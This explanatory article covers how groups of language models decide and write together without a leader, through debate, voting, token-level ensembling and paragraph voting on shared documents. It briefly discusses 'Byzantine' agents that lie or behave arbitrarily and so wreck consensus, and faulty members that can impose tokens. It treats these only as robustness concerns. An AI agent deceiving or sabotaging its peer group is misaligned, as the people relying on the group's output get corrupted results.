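# How AI models write and decide together without a leader

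## What does it mean for AI models to work together without a leader?

AI models work together without a leader when several of them produce one text or decision and none can assign work to the others or overrule them. Engineers have built such groups to answer exam questions, write software and steer robots. The most studied form is debate, in which models exchange and revise answers over several rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 papers on debate, with 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025, even though its search ended in July 2025. Most systems that combine several models still have a central component that directs the rest, according to *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026).

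### Models, agents and coordinators

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so a model may read and write "unhelpful" as "un", "help" and "ful". Before choosing each token, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The library is closed on", it might give 0.6 to "Monday" and 0.3 to "Sunday", and spread the remaining 0.1 over the rest of its vocabulary. The model picks one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution.

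An agent is a language model set up to take actions over many steps, such as reading a folder of complaints, drafting a reply to each and saving the replies as files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight, among an agent's typical actions. One model can also run as several agents at once, each with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. In 81.5% of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues examined, every agent ran on the same underlying model, so "a group of models" often means several copies of one.

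A coordinator is an agent that assigns work to the others or decides the result. For example, it might split a program into modules, hand them out and assemble what comes back. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey, calls this agent a central controller and says the other agents can communicate only with it. A peer group has no coordinator. In *DecArena* (2026), a test environment for peer groups, an agent that receives a request decides locally whether to carry it out with a resource it owns, return a result, refuse, or pass the request to a neighbour.

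*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that a coordinator decides: how to combine the agents' outputs, whether to override any of them, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when to stop. A group of peers still has to settle all four, whether by a fixed procedure, through the members' own behaviour, or through a member who has quietly taken over part of the coordinator's job.

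Peer groups produce joint decisions and joint texts. A joint decision is a single value, such as answer C on an exam or a budget of 40,000 dollars. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) distinguishes this from a set of independent answers because the members have to end on the same value. In its experiments, they do this by repeatedly proposing numbers and exchanging messages. A joint text is a sentence or a document. Counting votes works well for decisions because members often pick the same option, but two drafts of a paragraph almost never match word for word, so a group that writes has to vote on pieces, blend wordings, or average the members' next-token distributions.

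"Collaborative dictation" here means only that several models compose one text. It is not an established technical term.

### Proposing, combining, stopping

Any leaderless method needs a way for members to make proposals, a way to turn those proposals into one result, and a way to end.

Members can propose answers all at once, without seeing each other's, or in turn, with each member reading what came before. When they take turns, few contributions are independent. In a debate of three agents over four rounds, only the first of the twelve contributions is uninfluenced by the others. Motger and colleagues found the two arrangements about equally common, with simultaneous proposals in 47.0% of designs and turn-taking in 42.4%. Most of the remaining designs mixed the two.

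To combine their answers, models need an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns several proposals, votes or probabilities into one result. Different rules can give different results from the same proposals. Suppose three models estimate how many days a road repair will take and propose 10, 10 and 16. A majority vote gives 10, while the mean gives 12, which no model proposed. A unanimity rule gives no result. Among the 97 debate designs in the survey that specified a rule, 46.4% used a majority vote, 20.6% required unanimity and 4.1% used an average.

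The group's answer can depend on when the discussion stops, because members change their answers as they talk. Designers usually set a fixed number of rounds, or stop the discussion when everyone agrees, with a cap on rounds in case that never happens.

### Where authority can remain

A group with no formal coordinator can still give one member, or one person outside the group, most of the influence. There are four places to look for this.

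Even without a leader, the order of speaking can affect whose answer a group adopts. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates between two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, with four rounds of turn-taking and a majority vote over the last answers. They changed only whether the stronger model spoke before or after the weaker pair. Among the questions where the two sides started with different answers and the debate adopted one of them, the stronger model's answer won 79.84% of the time when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Accuracy changed much less, from 68.78% to 66.43%.

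The effect may not hold everywhere. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. In the early rounds, attitudes leaned towards whichever partisan had opened the debate, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. The contrast might arise because those debates measured attitudes and the agents did not have to agree on an exam answer. Few other experiments can help settle the question, since Motger and colleagues report that researchers rarely control for speaking order.

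Authority can also lie with whoever merges the drafts. Language Log's *LLM Council* describes a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which several companies' models answer a question, then review and rank one another's answers as peers. A "Chairman LLM" then writes the final response, which makes it a coordinator. In 39.1% of the surveyed debate designs, a judge, moderator or "captain" had the final word. Software can also do the merging, as in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), where each agent keeps its own context and the surrounding software combines their responses into one joint action.

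Whoever decides when a debate ends can also influence its outcome. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that designers can add to almost any debate. A separate judge model scores how closely the group agrees, and the debate ends once the scores give enough evidence of agreement. The judge never proposes an answer, but it can still determine the outcome by scoring a partial agreement too generously and ending the debate early. The proposal assumes that the judge works reliably.

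Finally, control can lie in the rules themselves. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) built a system they call leaderless, and no member leads the others. "Worker" agents answer a question in parallel, "evaluator" agents score every answer, a formula combines the scores, and the highest-scoring answer wins. But the designers decided which models would be workers and which evaluators, and they made the more capable ones evaluators. They also chose the five scoring criteria, which cover contradicted facts, invented facts, departures from the instructions, departures from the context and faulty logic, so an answer earns nothing for being short or easy to read. They set the time limits and a tie-break that depends on a computed hash value. Instructions to individual members are also rules of this kind. When Xu and colleagues prompted the stronger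 model to be less agreeable, the share of disagreements it won rose by 9.55 points, with no change to the vote.

A small example shows how the four interact. Three models, A, B and C, have to write a one-line public notice about a water shut-off. A drafts "Mill Street: no water on Tuesday, 9 a.m. to noon." B's draft gives the same day and hours and adds advice to fill a jug beforehand. C's draft gives the same hours, but on Thursday.

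If A speaks first and the others read A's line before writing their own, C may drop Thursday before anyone sees it. B decides whether to keep the jug if B merges the drafts, but has only one vote in three if a program counts votes on each detail. After one round the count is two to one for Tuesday, but another round in which C explains where Thursday came from might reverse it, so anyone who can end the discussion early can in effect pick the day. If the town clerk who set up the task allowed only a place, a day and a time, no member can get the jug into the notice, even if the other two want it there.

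A careful designer can have the models draft simultaneously, let a program count the votes and fix the number of rounds in advance. These changes take the special powers away from A, B and C, but they are three more rules written by the clerk.

Some of these kinds of authority are more serious than others. A member who may reword the final text can overrule the others, so the group is not a group of peers. Speaking first gives a member influence, but the others can resist it. Fixed rules bind every member equally and anyone can inspect them beforehand, so a group that runs on them can still be called leaderless, although the people who wrote the rules still influence it.

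### Agreement and correctness

Suppose C accepts Tuesday, so all three models agree. The group has reached consensus, which means that all properly working members hold the same value or text. But the water company's works order, which none of them opened, schedules the shut-off for Thursday.

More discussion cannot fix this, because passing reports around spreads the evidence the group already has, right or wrong, and adds none. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) shows this with invented operational records, such as the dispatch state of a warehouse. Each record had two possible values, and the experimenters picked the true one at random. Models saw three earlier reports and a warning that the reports might be stale or wrong, but they could not see the record. They had no way to recover the true value, since nothing a model learns in training bears on a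 random pick, but a check that read the record directly could recover it.

Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right when the members reached it separately, because their answers are unlikely to match by chance. It is much weaker evidence when one member took the answer from another's draft, so it is risky to end a debate as soon as everyone agrees. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tested this stopping rule on questions from several fields and found that debates ended early, on average between round 1.36 and round 1.81. When the agents agreed before the last round, their answer was correct between 67.9% and 94.9% of the time, depending on the field. In the worst field, about a third of these unanimous answers were wrong, and there was no way to tell which ones from the agreement alone.

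A group of AI models does not reliably settle on the truth, even when most of its members start with the right answer. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) had 32 agents exchange messages about a claim in a network. When 24 of them began on the correct side, that side won only 28% to 45% of the runs. As the title suggests, the study ties such outcomes to how much a message can carry and how the claim is phrased, so the percentages may not hold in other set-ups.

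### Why leave the leader out?

The most common reason for working without a leader is that a coordinator is a single point of failure. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* that the whole system may collapse if the central agent fails, whereas a decentralised group can carry on without some of its members. Jo and Park add that a leader is an obvious target for attack, and that a system has to start again each time it replaces one bad leader with another. The argument is most convincing for members that crash or fall silent, and less so for members that lie. In the experiments of *Can AI Agents Agree?*, a single Byzantine agent, one that may behave in any way, was enough to wreck consensus.

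People also hope to pool models' varied strengths, so that one model catches what another misses. The evidence suggests that this depends on how their answers are combined. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) compared ways of combining several models' answers on four small test sets. The best single model averaged 55.6%, a majority vote 52.2%, and a combining method trained for the purpose 60.3%. The group's answers therefore contained more useful information than the best model's alone, but majority voting lost it. The trained method recovered it by learning how far to trust each answer, which gives the merging step a good deal of authority. Groups made of copies of one model have less variety to pool.

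The remaining reason is that nobody has to trust any one model. Jo and Park give the example of seven agents whose leader proposes a mediocre answer, which passes with four votes although better answers existed that never came to a vote. Scoring every answer avoids this problem. Their own system still depends on trust, however, because it works only if a majority of the workers and a majority of the evaluators are honest.

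Working without a leader also has drawbacks. If every member may talk to every other, a group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible channels, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. If one of the twenty coordinates the rest, the group needs only 19. Members may also duplicate or overwrite one another's work. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents sets of twenty small programming tasks. The median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the researchers divided the tasks beforehand, but only 0.88 times as fast when the agents divided the tasks themselves. The median number of failed tests also rose from 4 to 19 when the agents divided the tasks. However, the self-organising teams lost less time waiting for slow members, because a free agent could pick up unfinished work.

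The comparison slightly disadvantages peers, since a division of labour that researchers prepare in advance is probably better than one a coordinator agent would improvise. Kim and colleagues, who did use coordinator agents, measured nearly the same communication overhead with a coordinator (285% above a single agent) as without one (263%). Results on success rates also conflict. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) cites one leaderless system that beat centrally directed ones on mathematics and logic questions, and a robot study in which the leaderless design had the lowest success rate of those tested.

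## How can several models write one sentence together?

Several models can write one sentence together by merging their predictions for each token, a method called token-level ensembling. Each model reads the text so far and computes a probability distribution over the next token. Software merges these distributions into one, picks a token from it and adds that token to the shared text. The models then repeat the process with the longer text. Because there are no separate drafts, speaking order has no effect and no model merges the others' work. The merging formula largely determines how much influence each model has.

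### Averages and vetoes

Suppose three models are completing the sentence "On public holidays the library is", and "closed" and "open" are the only plausible tokens. The usual way to merge their distributions is a weighted average. If pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives to token y, and the weights wᵢ are positive numbers that add up to 1, the merged probability is

P(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y).

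The main alternative is the normalised geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them:

G(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × … × pₙ(y)^wₙ ÷ Z.

Here Z is the sum of these products over all tokens, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. With three equal weights, each exponent is 1/3, so the formula takes a cube root.

| | "closed" | "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
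| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The average of the three models' probabilities for "open" is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.95)/3 = 0.55. The geometric mean for "open" is the cube root of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.114, which is about 0.485. For "closed", it is the cube root of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.021, which is about 0.276. Dividing 0.485 by the sum of the two geometric means, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives "open" a probability of about 0.64.

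Both formulas favour "open", although "closed" would win a majority vote by two to one. The formulas take account of how confident each model is, and the model that prefers "open" is much more confident than the other two. This helps if confident models tend to be right, but does harm if one is confidently wrong.

The two formulas differ most when a model gives a token almost no probability, which acts almost as a veto under the geometric mean. Suppose the third model lowers "closed" from 0.05 to 0.001. The average for "closed" falls only from 0.45 to 0.43, because the other two models still contribute as much as before, but the geometric mean falls from 0.36 to 0.13. If the third model goes down to one in a million, the average stays at 0.43 and the geometric mean drops to 0.015. At exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever probabilities the other models give.

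A model that can veto tokens can also impose one, because putting nearly all its probability on one token nearly vetoes the rest. In an equal average of three models, a faulty model can add at most a third to the probability of a bad token, but under the geometric mean it can push that token close to certainty unless another model gives it almost no probability.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places both formulas in one family, the generalised means, controlled by a parameter τ. Setting τ to 1 gives the average, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean. At minus infinity, each token gets the lowest probability that any member gives it, again rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the library example, this raises "open" to 0.86. When τ is above zero, a token stays possible as long as one member gives it some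 probability, but when τ is zero or less, any member can rule out a token by giving it zero probability. Consensus sampling, a safety method that withholds output when models agree too little, also relies on letting members block one another.

### Taking random turns

Averaging normally requires every model to run for every token, which makes a group of three about three times as expensive as one model. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, point out that this is unnecessary. The software can pick one model at random for each token, using the weights as probabilities, and sample the token from that model alone. The proof takes two lines:

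Pr(next token is y) = the sum over all i of Pr(model i is picked) × Pr(model i produces y)

= w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y) = P(y).

In the library example, picking one of the three models at random, with equal chances, to write the next word produces "open" with probability 0.55, the same as averaging. The two methods match in this way after any text so far, so they also produce any complete text with the same probability. Averaging therefore involves less compromise than it seems to, because its output is indistinguishable from that of models taking random turns.

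Across four groups of models, Fu and colleagues found that random picking was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the models one after the other for each token. With two small models on one type of GPU, random picking produced 58.3 tokens a second, compared with 32.7 for running them in sequence and 63.7 for a single model. Running the pair side by side on separate GPUs produced only 34.6, because the GPUs had to communicate at every token. A model that has missed several turns has to read the tokens it missed, but it can do so in one pass, which takes about as long as producing one token.

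Averaging and random picking gave nearly the same accuracy, as the proof predicts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 79.8% and 79.4% alone. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.) Together they scored 83.1% with averaging and 83.0% with random picking. The combined scores use the weights that scored best in a search, so they probably overstate the gain over a single model.

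The equivalence fails when a system always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, a common setting called greedy decoding. In the library example, "open" has the highest average probability, so greedy decoding on the averaged distribution writes "open" every time. If the software instead picks a model at random and takes that model's top token, it writes "closed" two times out of three, because two of the three models rank "closed" first, and the third model's confidence has no effect. Random picking does not reproduce the geometric mean either, because the models that aren't picked cannot rule out a token.

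### One choice per token or one per text

Another method is to pick one model at random and let it write the whole text, but on average this can't be more accurate than the best model. If one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 60%, picking between them with equal odds gives 70%, and changing the odds can't raise this above 80%. Chan and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any weighted average of the models' probabilities for whole texts.

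Picking a model again for each token removes the limit, because one model can continue what another began. A model that would have set up a calculation wrongly may finish it correctly from another's first line, although a weak model can also spoil a good start. Token-level averaging keeps the models' weights fixed, whereas when the whole-text average is generated token by token, a model's weight rises whenever it gave the latest token a higher probability than the others did.

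Chan and colleagues use the whole-text limit to explain why token-level averaging often does worse than the best member, but their proof does not cover token-level averaging. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, measured a score of 83.1%, which is higher than either member's.

The geometric mean gives different results when software applies it to whole texts instead of one token at a time. Chan and colleagues showed this with GPT-2, an early language model, and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities under both prompts should favour physicists who also wrote books. The token-by-token version gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a plausible start after either prompt, and rescaling the probabilities at every step hides how little the two sets of predictions overlap later in the text.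 The researchers also compared both versions with a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The whole-text scores correlated almost perfectly with that prompt's scores, at 0.958, while the correlation for the token-by-token scores was 0.090, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Nobody can compute the whole-text version exactly, because it would require the probability of every possible text. Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that develops several partial texts in parallel, ten in most of their tests. After each extension, the software updates a weight that reflects how much probability the models jointly give that text. When a few texts hold most of the weight, the software replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones.

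Chan and colleagues tested pairs drawn from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 (14B), as well as single models under two different prompts. The tasks included mathematics, database queries and sorting words. Formulas that allow a veto generally beat both averaging and the best single member, except on multiple-choice questions, where they gained little. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with existing averaging methods is somewhat unfair, because averaging does badly when the paired models differ a lot in accuracy, as these did.

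### When models split words differently

The formulas assume that all the models choose from the same list of tokens, but models from different developers rarely do. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually build a model's vocabulary from statistics of its training data, so independently trained models end up with different vocabularies.

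This causes trouble when the software merges the distributions. Suppose one model gives the token "Sofia" a probability of 0.4, and another gives 0.4 to "So", which it would follow with "fia". Both tokens lead to the same name, but a simple average counts them as separate options.

It causes worse trouble when the chosen token goes back to the models. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name as its example. The group picks "So" as the start of "Sofia", but one member's vocabulary has "Sofia" as a single token. That member now has to continue the name from "So", which it would hardly ever have done in training, because the name was always a single token there. Its next-token distribution becomes unreliable, and it proposes a stray character, "Ã". The error enters the shared text, all the models read it, and in a long answer the group may keep repeating such characters.

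How often two models split words into the same tokens depends on the models. Yun and colleagues checked 5,000 common English words and found that any two of InternLM3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B split only 40% to 60% of them identically. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B split more than 99% identically.

*Determine-Then-Ensemble* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UniTE, a widely used response. Earlier methods matched up the models' entire vocabularies, which takes a lot of computing at every step. UniTE pools only each model's most probable tokens, for example the top ten, into one shortlist. It then expands the shortlist using each model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and merges the candidates' probabilities. This makes the distributions comparable with little computation. It does not solve the "Sofia" problem, because the winning token may still split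 a word where one of the models never would.

Other methods have the models write in a common unit of text. The smallest is the byte, the unit in which computers store text, which Chan and colleagues used for pairs of models with different vocabularies. Every model can work in bytes, but writing a word then takes many more steps. Chijiwa and colleagues convert each model to the largest vocabulary that all the models share, using a method that in theory leaves the probability of every text unchanged. In their tests, this was about as accurate as working in bytes and more efficient.

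*Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets each model keep its own tokens. The software looks for a high-scoring combination of tokens, one from each model, whose resulting texts do not contradict each other. If one model has written "tokenization" and the other has only reached "token iz", the first waits while the second catches up. The method often produced better translations than either model alone. Wicks and colleagues chose translation because a sentence has few good translations, so models tend to agree early. The method may be slower or less effective for freer writing.

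The common unit can also be a whole word. One model may split "Llama" into "Lla" and "ma", and another into "Ll" and "ama". *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets each model finish the word before anything is compared. A word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.

Hao and colleagues also discard any distribution far from the rest, reasoning that there is usually one right answer and many different wrong ones. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and keep only distributions within 0.1 of another. In the library example, the first two models are about 0.02 apart, and the third is at least 0.7 from both. The filter would drop the third model, and the average of the other two would give "closed" 0.65, reversing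 the result. This helps only if the third model is wrong. On four sets of arithmetic problems, the complete method averaged 83.4%, compared with 82.1% for the best of its three models and 81.6% for a majority vote. The filter therefore probably helps more often than it hurts, at least on questions with a single right answer.

### Averaging only where it is safe

Yun and colleagues took another approach, which is to average at only a few carefully chosen tokens. Their algorithm, SAFE, makes the best-performing model the "drafter" and the others "verifiers", and repeats three steps:

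1. Generate. The drafter writes the next five tokens alone.
2. Verify. Each verifier splits the same text into its own tokens and computes its probabilities for the whole stretch in a single pass. The software then looks for the first token where averaging is both safe and necessary.
3. Ensemble. At that token, the software averages all the models' distributions and writes the most probable token. It discards the rest of the draft, and the drafter continues from there. If no token in the stretch qualifies, the draft stands.

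Averaging at a token is safe if the text before it ends at a token boundary for every verifier. Suppose the drafter writes "Incorrect" as "Inc", "orr" and "ect", and a verifier encodes the whole word as one token. SAFE will not average at "orr" or "ect", because the verifier would have to continue from the middle of its token. It may average at the token after "ect", because both models have completed the word by then.

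Averaging is unnecessary if it would only confirm the drafter's token. SAFE skips a token when either of two conditions holds:

- The drafter's token is the top choice of every verifier. It was also the drafter's own top choice, since the system uses greedy decoding, so no other token can have a higher average.
- The token's average probability across all the models, including the drafter, is above one half. All the probabilities add up to 1, so no other token can reach one half as well.

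The software can check both conditions without matching up the vocabularies, which is the expensive part of averaging.

The main test was MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that the models solved step by step. The pair was InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 72.4% |
| InternLM3-8B alone | 74.8% |
| UniTE, averaging at every token | 59.6% |
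| UniTE with SAFE | 77.6% |

When averaging at every token, the pair scored 15 points below its better member. With SAFE, the pair beat that member by 2.8 points, or 14 questions. In the paper's main comparison, SAFE scored slightly lower, at 77.4%, and averaged at only 3.8% of the tokens. The loss from constant averaging is therefore much better established than the gain from SAFE.

Other results support the idea that split words cause most of the damage. When the same two models picked multiple-choice answers without writing out any reasoning, UniTE roughly matched the better model, scoring 69.4% against 68.9% on one test and 88.4% against 88.6% on another. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B split nearly all words identically, and averaging them at every token raised the MATH500 score from 49.8% for the better model to 54.0%. But it lowered the GSM8K score from 85.9% to 80.0%, and SAFE recovered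 only part of the loss, so averaging at every token must have other drawbacks too.

SAFE is best described as a group with a privileged member, the drafter, although the verifiers can still overrule it at many points. A designer gives the drafter this role after comparing the models' test scores. In the middle of a word, at a point where a verifier would not split it, the drafter decides alone, even if the verifiers disagree. When SAFE skips a token under the other of the two conditions, the drafter gains no extra power, because a full average would have produced the same token.

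Designers also influence the result by choosing which models to combine. Yao and colleagues found that models gain more from ensembling when they perform about equally well. Very different response styles can prevent any gain, even between models of similar ability, while vocabulary size matters little. Adding a model does not always help. In tests by Yun and colleagues, three models did not consistently beat two, and Hao and colleagues give an example of a problem that two models solved together but failed to solve when a third was added.

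Most of these experiments used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. Yun and colleagues also tested a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, which scored 81.6% on MATH500 together, compared with 80.8% for the better one alone. They did not test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The extra length would give a mid-word error more chances to spread.

### What the models have to reveal

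To average distributions, the software needs each model's probabilities for at least the most likely tokens at every step. It must also be able to give each model the group's text and have it continue from exactly where that text ends. SAFE needs verifiers to give probabilities for text that another model produced.

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own hardware has all of this, and the language models named so far for these experiments are of that kind. A company that sells access through an online service decides how much to reveal. It may return probabilities for a short list of tokens, or only the finished text, and what it returns may vary from model to model. A designer who wants to include a commercial model therefore has to check what the service currently offers for that model.

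When models take random turns, the software only needs one sampled token at a time, so a model that hides its probabilities could take part if its service can add a single token to a given text. If the models have different vocabularies, they would also have to switch only between words to avoid the "Sofia" problem.

### Models that do not write from left to right

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, choosing the words they are most confident about first. Because they don't write from left to right, they have no next token to average. Halfway through, one model may have filled in the third and ninth words while another has filled in the first and fifth.

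*Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) proposes a method called TIE, in which each model writes its own draft, typically for 16 steps. The software then scores every partial draft, copies the best one to all the models, and lets them continue from it.

The most reliable score in the tests counts how often a model's top candidates for the blanks in the final answer change while it fills in the reasoning. Fewer changes suggest a better draft. On general-knowledge questions, a model called LLaDA changed its candidates 1.8 times on average when its answer was right and 4.3 times when it was wrong. Copying drafts can also help a model correct its errors. When models that had answered incorrectly received the first third of another model's successful draft, they reached the right answer in 56% to 79% of cases.

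TIE has no permanent leader, but at each exchange a formula picks one model's draft to replace all the others, which makes that model the temporary leader. On GSM8K, the leader changed at about 24% of the exchanges. LLaDA and a second model, Dream, each scored just under 79% on that test, and together they reached 83.5%. Letting both finish and then choosing the steadier answer gave 80.3%, so most of the gain came from exchanging drafts as they wrote.

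The method did worse on HumanEval, a programming test. Dream scored 61.6% alone and LLaDA 45.7%, while the pair scored between 54.3% and 57.9%, depending on how the software rated the drafts. LLaDA probably replaced good drafts too often because it was so much weaker than Dream.

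## How can peers agree on a whole document?

Peers can agree on a whole document by voting on its paragraphs, uniting in support of a compromise draft, or editing one shared copy at the same time. These methods let members read a full passage before judging it, which they cannot do when software merges their next-token distributions. Members exchange only text and votes, so a model can take part even if its probabilities are unavailable. Most of the ideas come from work on groups of people, such as residents writing their building's rules, and researchers have since replaced the residents with language models.

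### Voting on paragraphs

Finanser and Talmon (2025), in *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, treat a document as an unordered set of paragraphs. Agents can act at any time, and software records each action as an event with an agent, a paragraph and a vote. The vote is +1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 for withdrawing an earlier vote. Proposing a paragraph counts as approving it. An agent's stance on a paragraph is its latest vote. After every event, an aggregation rule recomputes which paragraphs belong in the document, so the group always has a current text and never needs a final round.

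Finanser and Talmon compare rules by how well they satisfy the agents. An agent's satisfaction is the share of its votes that match the document. A vote matches if the agent approved a paragraph that the document includes or disapproved of one that it leaves out. The group's satisfaction is the sum over all agents, so an agent that votes on two paragraphs counts as much as one that votes on forty.

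The paper's main example has five agents, four paragraphs and 16 events. The table shows the stances after the last event, with a blank where an agent has no current vote.

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | + | + | + | + | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | + | | + | | 1/2 |
| Agent 3 | + | | − | + | 1/3 |
| Agent 4 | − | | − | + | 1/3 |
| Agent 5 | − | | | − | 1/2 |
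| Weighted approval | 1.08 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | |
| Weighted disapproval | 0.83 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | |

The relative majority rule weights each vote by one divided by the number of paragraphs the agent currently has a vote on, and includes a paragraph if its approvals outweigh its disapprovals. In this example, it includes all four paragraphs. Agents 1 and 2 are fully satisfied and score 1 each, agent 3 scores 2/3, agent 4 scores 1/3 and agent 5 scores 0, for a total of 3 out of 5.

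Paragraph p3 has two votes for and two against, so the weights decide it. Leaving it out would lower the group's satisfaction from 3 to 2.92. The paper's table leaves it out, but only because the calculation counts a vote on p4 that agent 2 had already withdrawn, which contradicts the paper's definitions. If agent 2 had kept that vote, each of its votes would have weighed 1/3 instead of 1/2, and p3 would have lost by 0.58 to 0.67. Agent 2 therefore got p3 into the document by withdrawing its support for p4. The rule lets an agent that cares about only one paragraph gain influence over it by voting on nothing else.

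The relative majority rule always produces a document with the highest possible total satisfaction. Each paragraph contributes separately to that total, adding its weighted approval if included and its weighted disapproval if excluded. The rule picks whichever option adds more, and picking the other would lower the total unless the two amounts are equal.

A document with high satisfaction can include paragraphs that few agents support, such as p2, which has only one approval. A designer can require a minimum share of agents to approve each paragraph. Requiring a quarter removes p2, but requiring three quarters removes every paragraph, because none has more than three approvals out of five.

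### Why the text may never settle

A group that writes a constitution also wants the text to stop changing. Finanser and Talmon call a rule stable if, whatever has happened so far, some further series of events would fix the document for good. The relative majority rule is not stable, because the agents can remove a paragraph by all voting against it, restore it by all approving it, and repeat this forever. Only relative majority rules always maximise satisfaction, so no stable rule can always do so.

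This impossibility result means only that members can always reopen the text. They may choose not to, and if they stop changing their votes, the document stops changing too.

The same problem affects every rule that depends only on the agents' current stances, as long as the rule can produce any possible document. The agents could withdraw all their votes, which returns the group to a blank document, and then vote in a different text. A stable rule therefore has to use the history of the process, such as the number of events so far.

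The bluntest way for peers to agree on a whole document is to freeze it after a set number of events. Finanser and Talmon call such rules harsh. They suit decisions with a deadline, such as some budgets, but they are easy to abuse. If the document freezes after seven events, one agent can send seven events in a row and shut everyone else out.

Smooth rules grow stricter gradually. They start from a paragraph's score s, such as the share of its votes that are approvals, and shrink it as events accumulate:

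adjusted score = s × e^(−α × t × (1 − s)).

Here t is the number of events so far and α controls how fast the rule tightens. A paragraph stays in while its adjusted score is at least 0.5. In the example, p1 has three approvals out of five votes, so s is 0.6. With α at 0.1, its adjusted score after 16 events is 0.6 × e^(−0.64), or about 0.32, so it drops out. Paragraph p4 has three approvals out of four votes and stays in with a score of 0.503. One more event that doesn't change p4's votes, such as a vote on another paragraph, would lower its score to 0.49 and remove it. After 100 events, a paragraph needs about 94% approval to stay.

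Smooth rules therefore protect an existing text from change but also remove paragraphs that most members still support. The paper's simpler simulations used 20 artificial agents with numerical opinions and ran for 300 events. When opinions clustered around one view, rules that ignored history ended with 5.3 paragraphs on average, harsh rules with 3.8 and smooth rules with 1.4. When opinions were spread evenly, the averages were 93.4, 6.5 and 32.8, in the same order. If a single agent approves a paragraph and nobody else votes on it, s is 1 and the score never shrinks, so the tightening doesn't affect that paragraph. This is why a smooth rule works best with a minimum number of approvals.

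### Paragraph voting with language models

Finanser and Talmon also ran the process with agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents wrote a city's climate policy. Each had an age, a sex and a level of education drawn from Israeli population statistics, and an attitude to climate action between active resistance and proactive support. At each step, a scheduler picked an agent at random and showed it the vote counts, its own votes and the current document. The agent then voted or proposed a paragraph of at most 20 words. The researchers tried 64 versions of the rules, with 20 or 40 agents and 150 or 250 events, and repeated each configuration five times. They measured stability as the share of events that left the document unchanged.

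No rule was best for both stability and satisfaction. Shorter runs favoured stability, while longer ones gave more options with high satisfaction. Adding agents raised satisfaction but made the document less stable. Finanser and Talmon conclude that a community should decide how much satisfaction it will give up for a stable document and choose a rule to match. This seems right, since a mission statement can change more often than a constitution.

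One shorter run, with 20 agents and 50 events, gives an example of such a document. Each paragraph needed 70% approval from the agents who voted on it.

| Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community gardens in urban areas | 12 | 5 | Included |
| No new sustainability initiatives in farming | 5 | 4 | Excluded |
| Workshops on sustainable gardening | 3 | 0 | Included |

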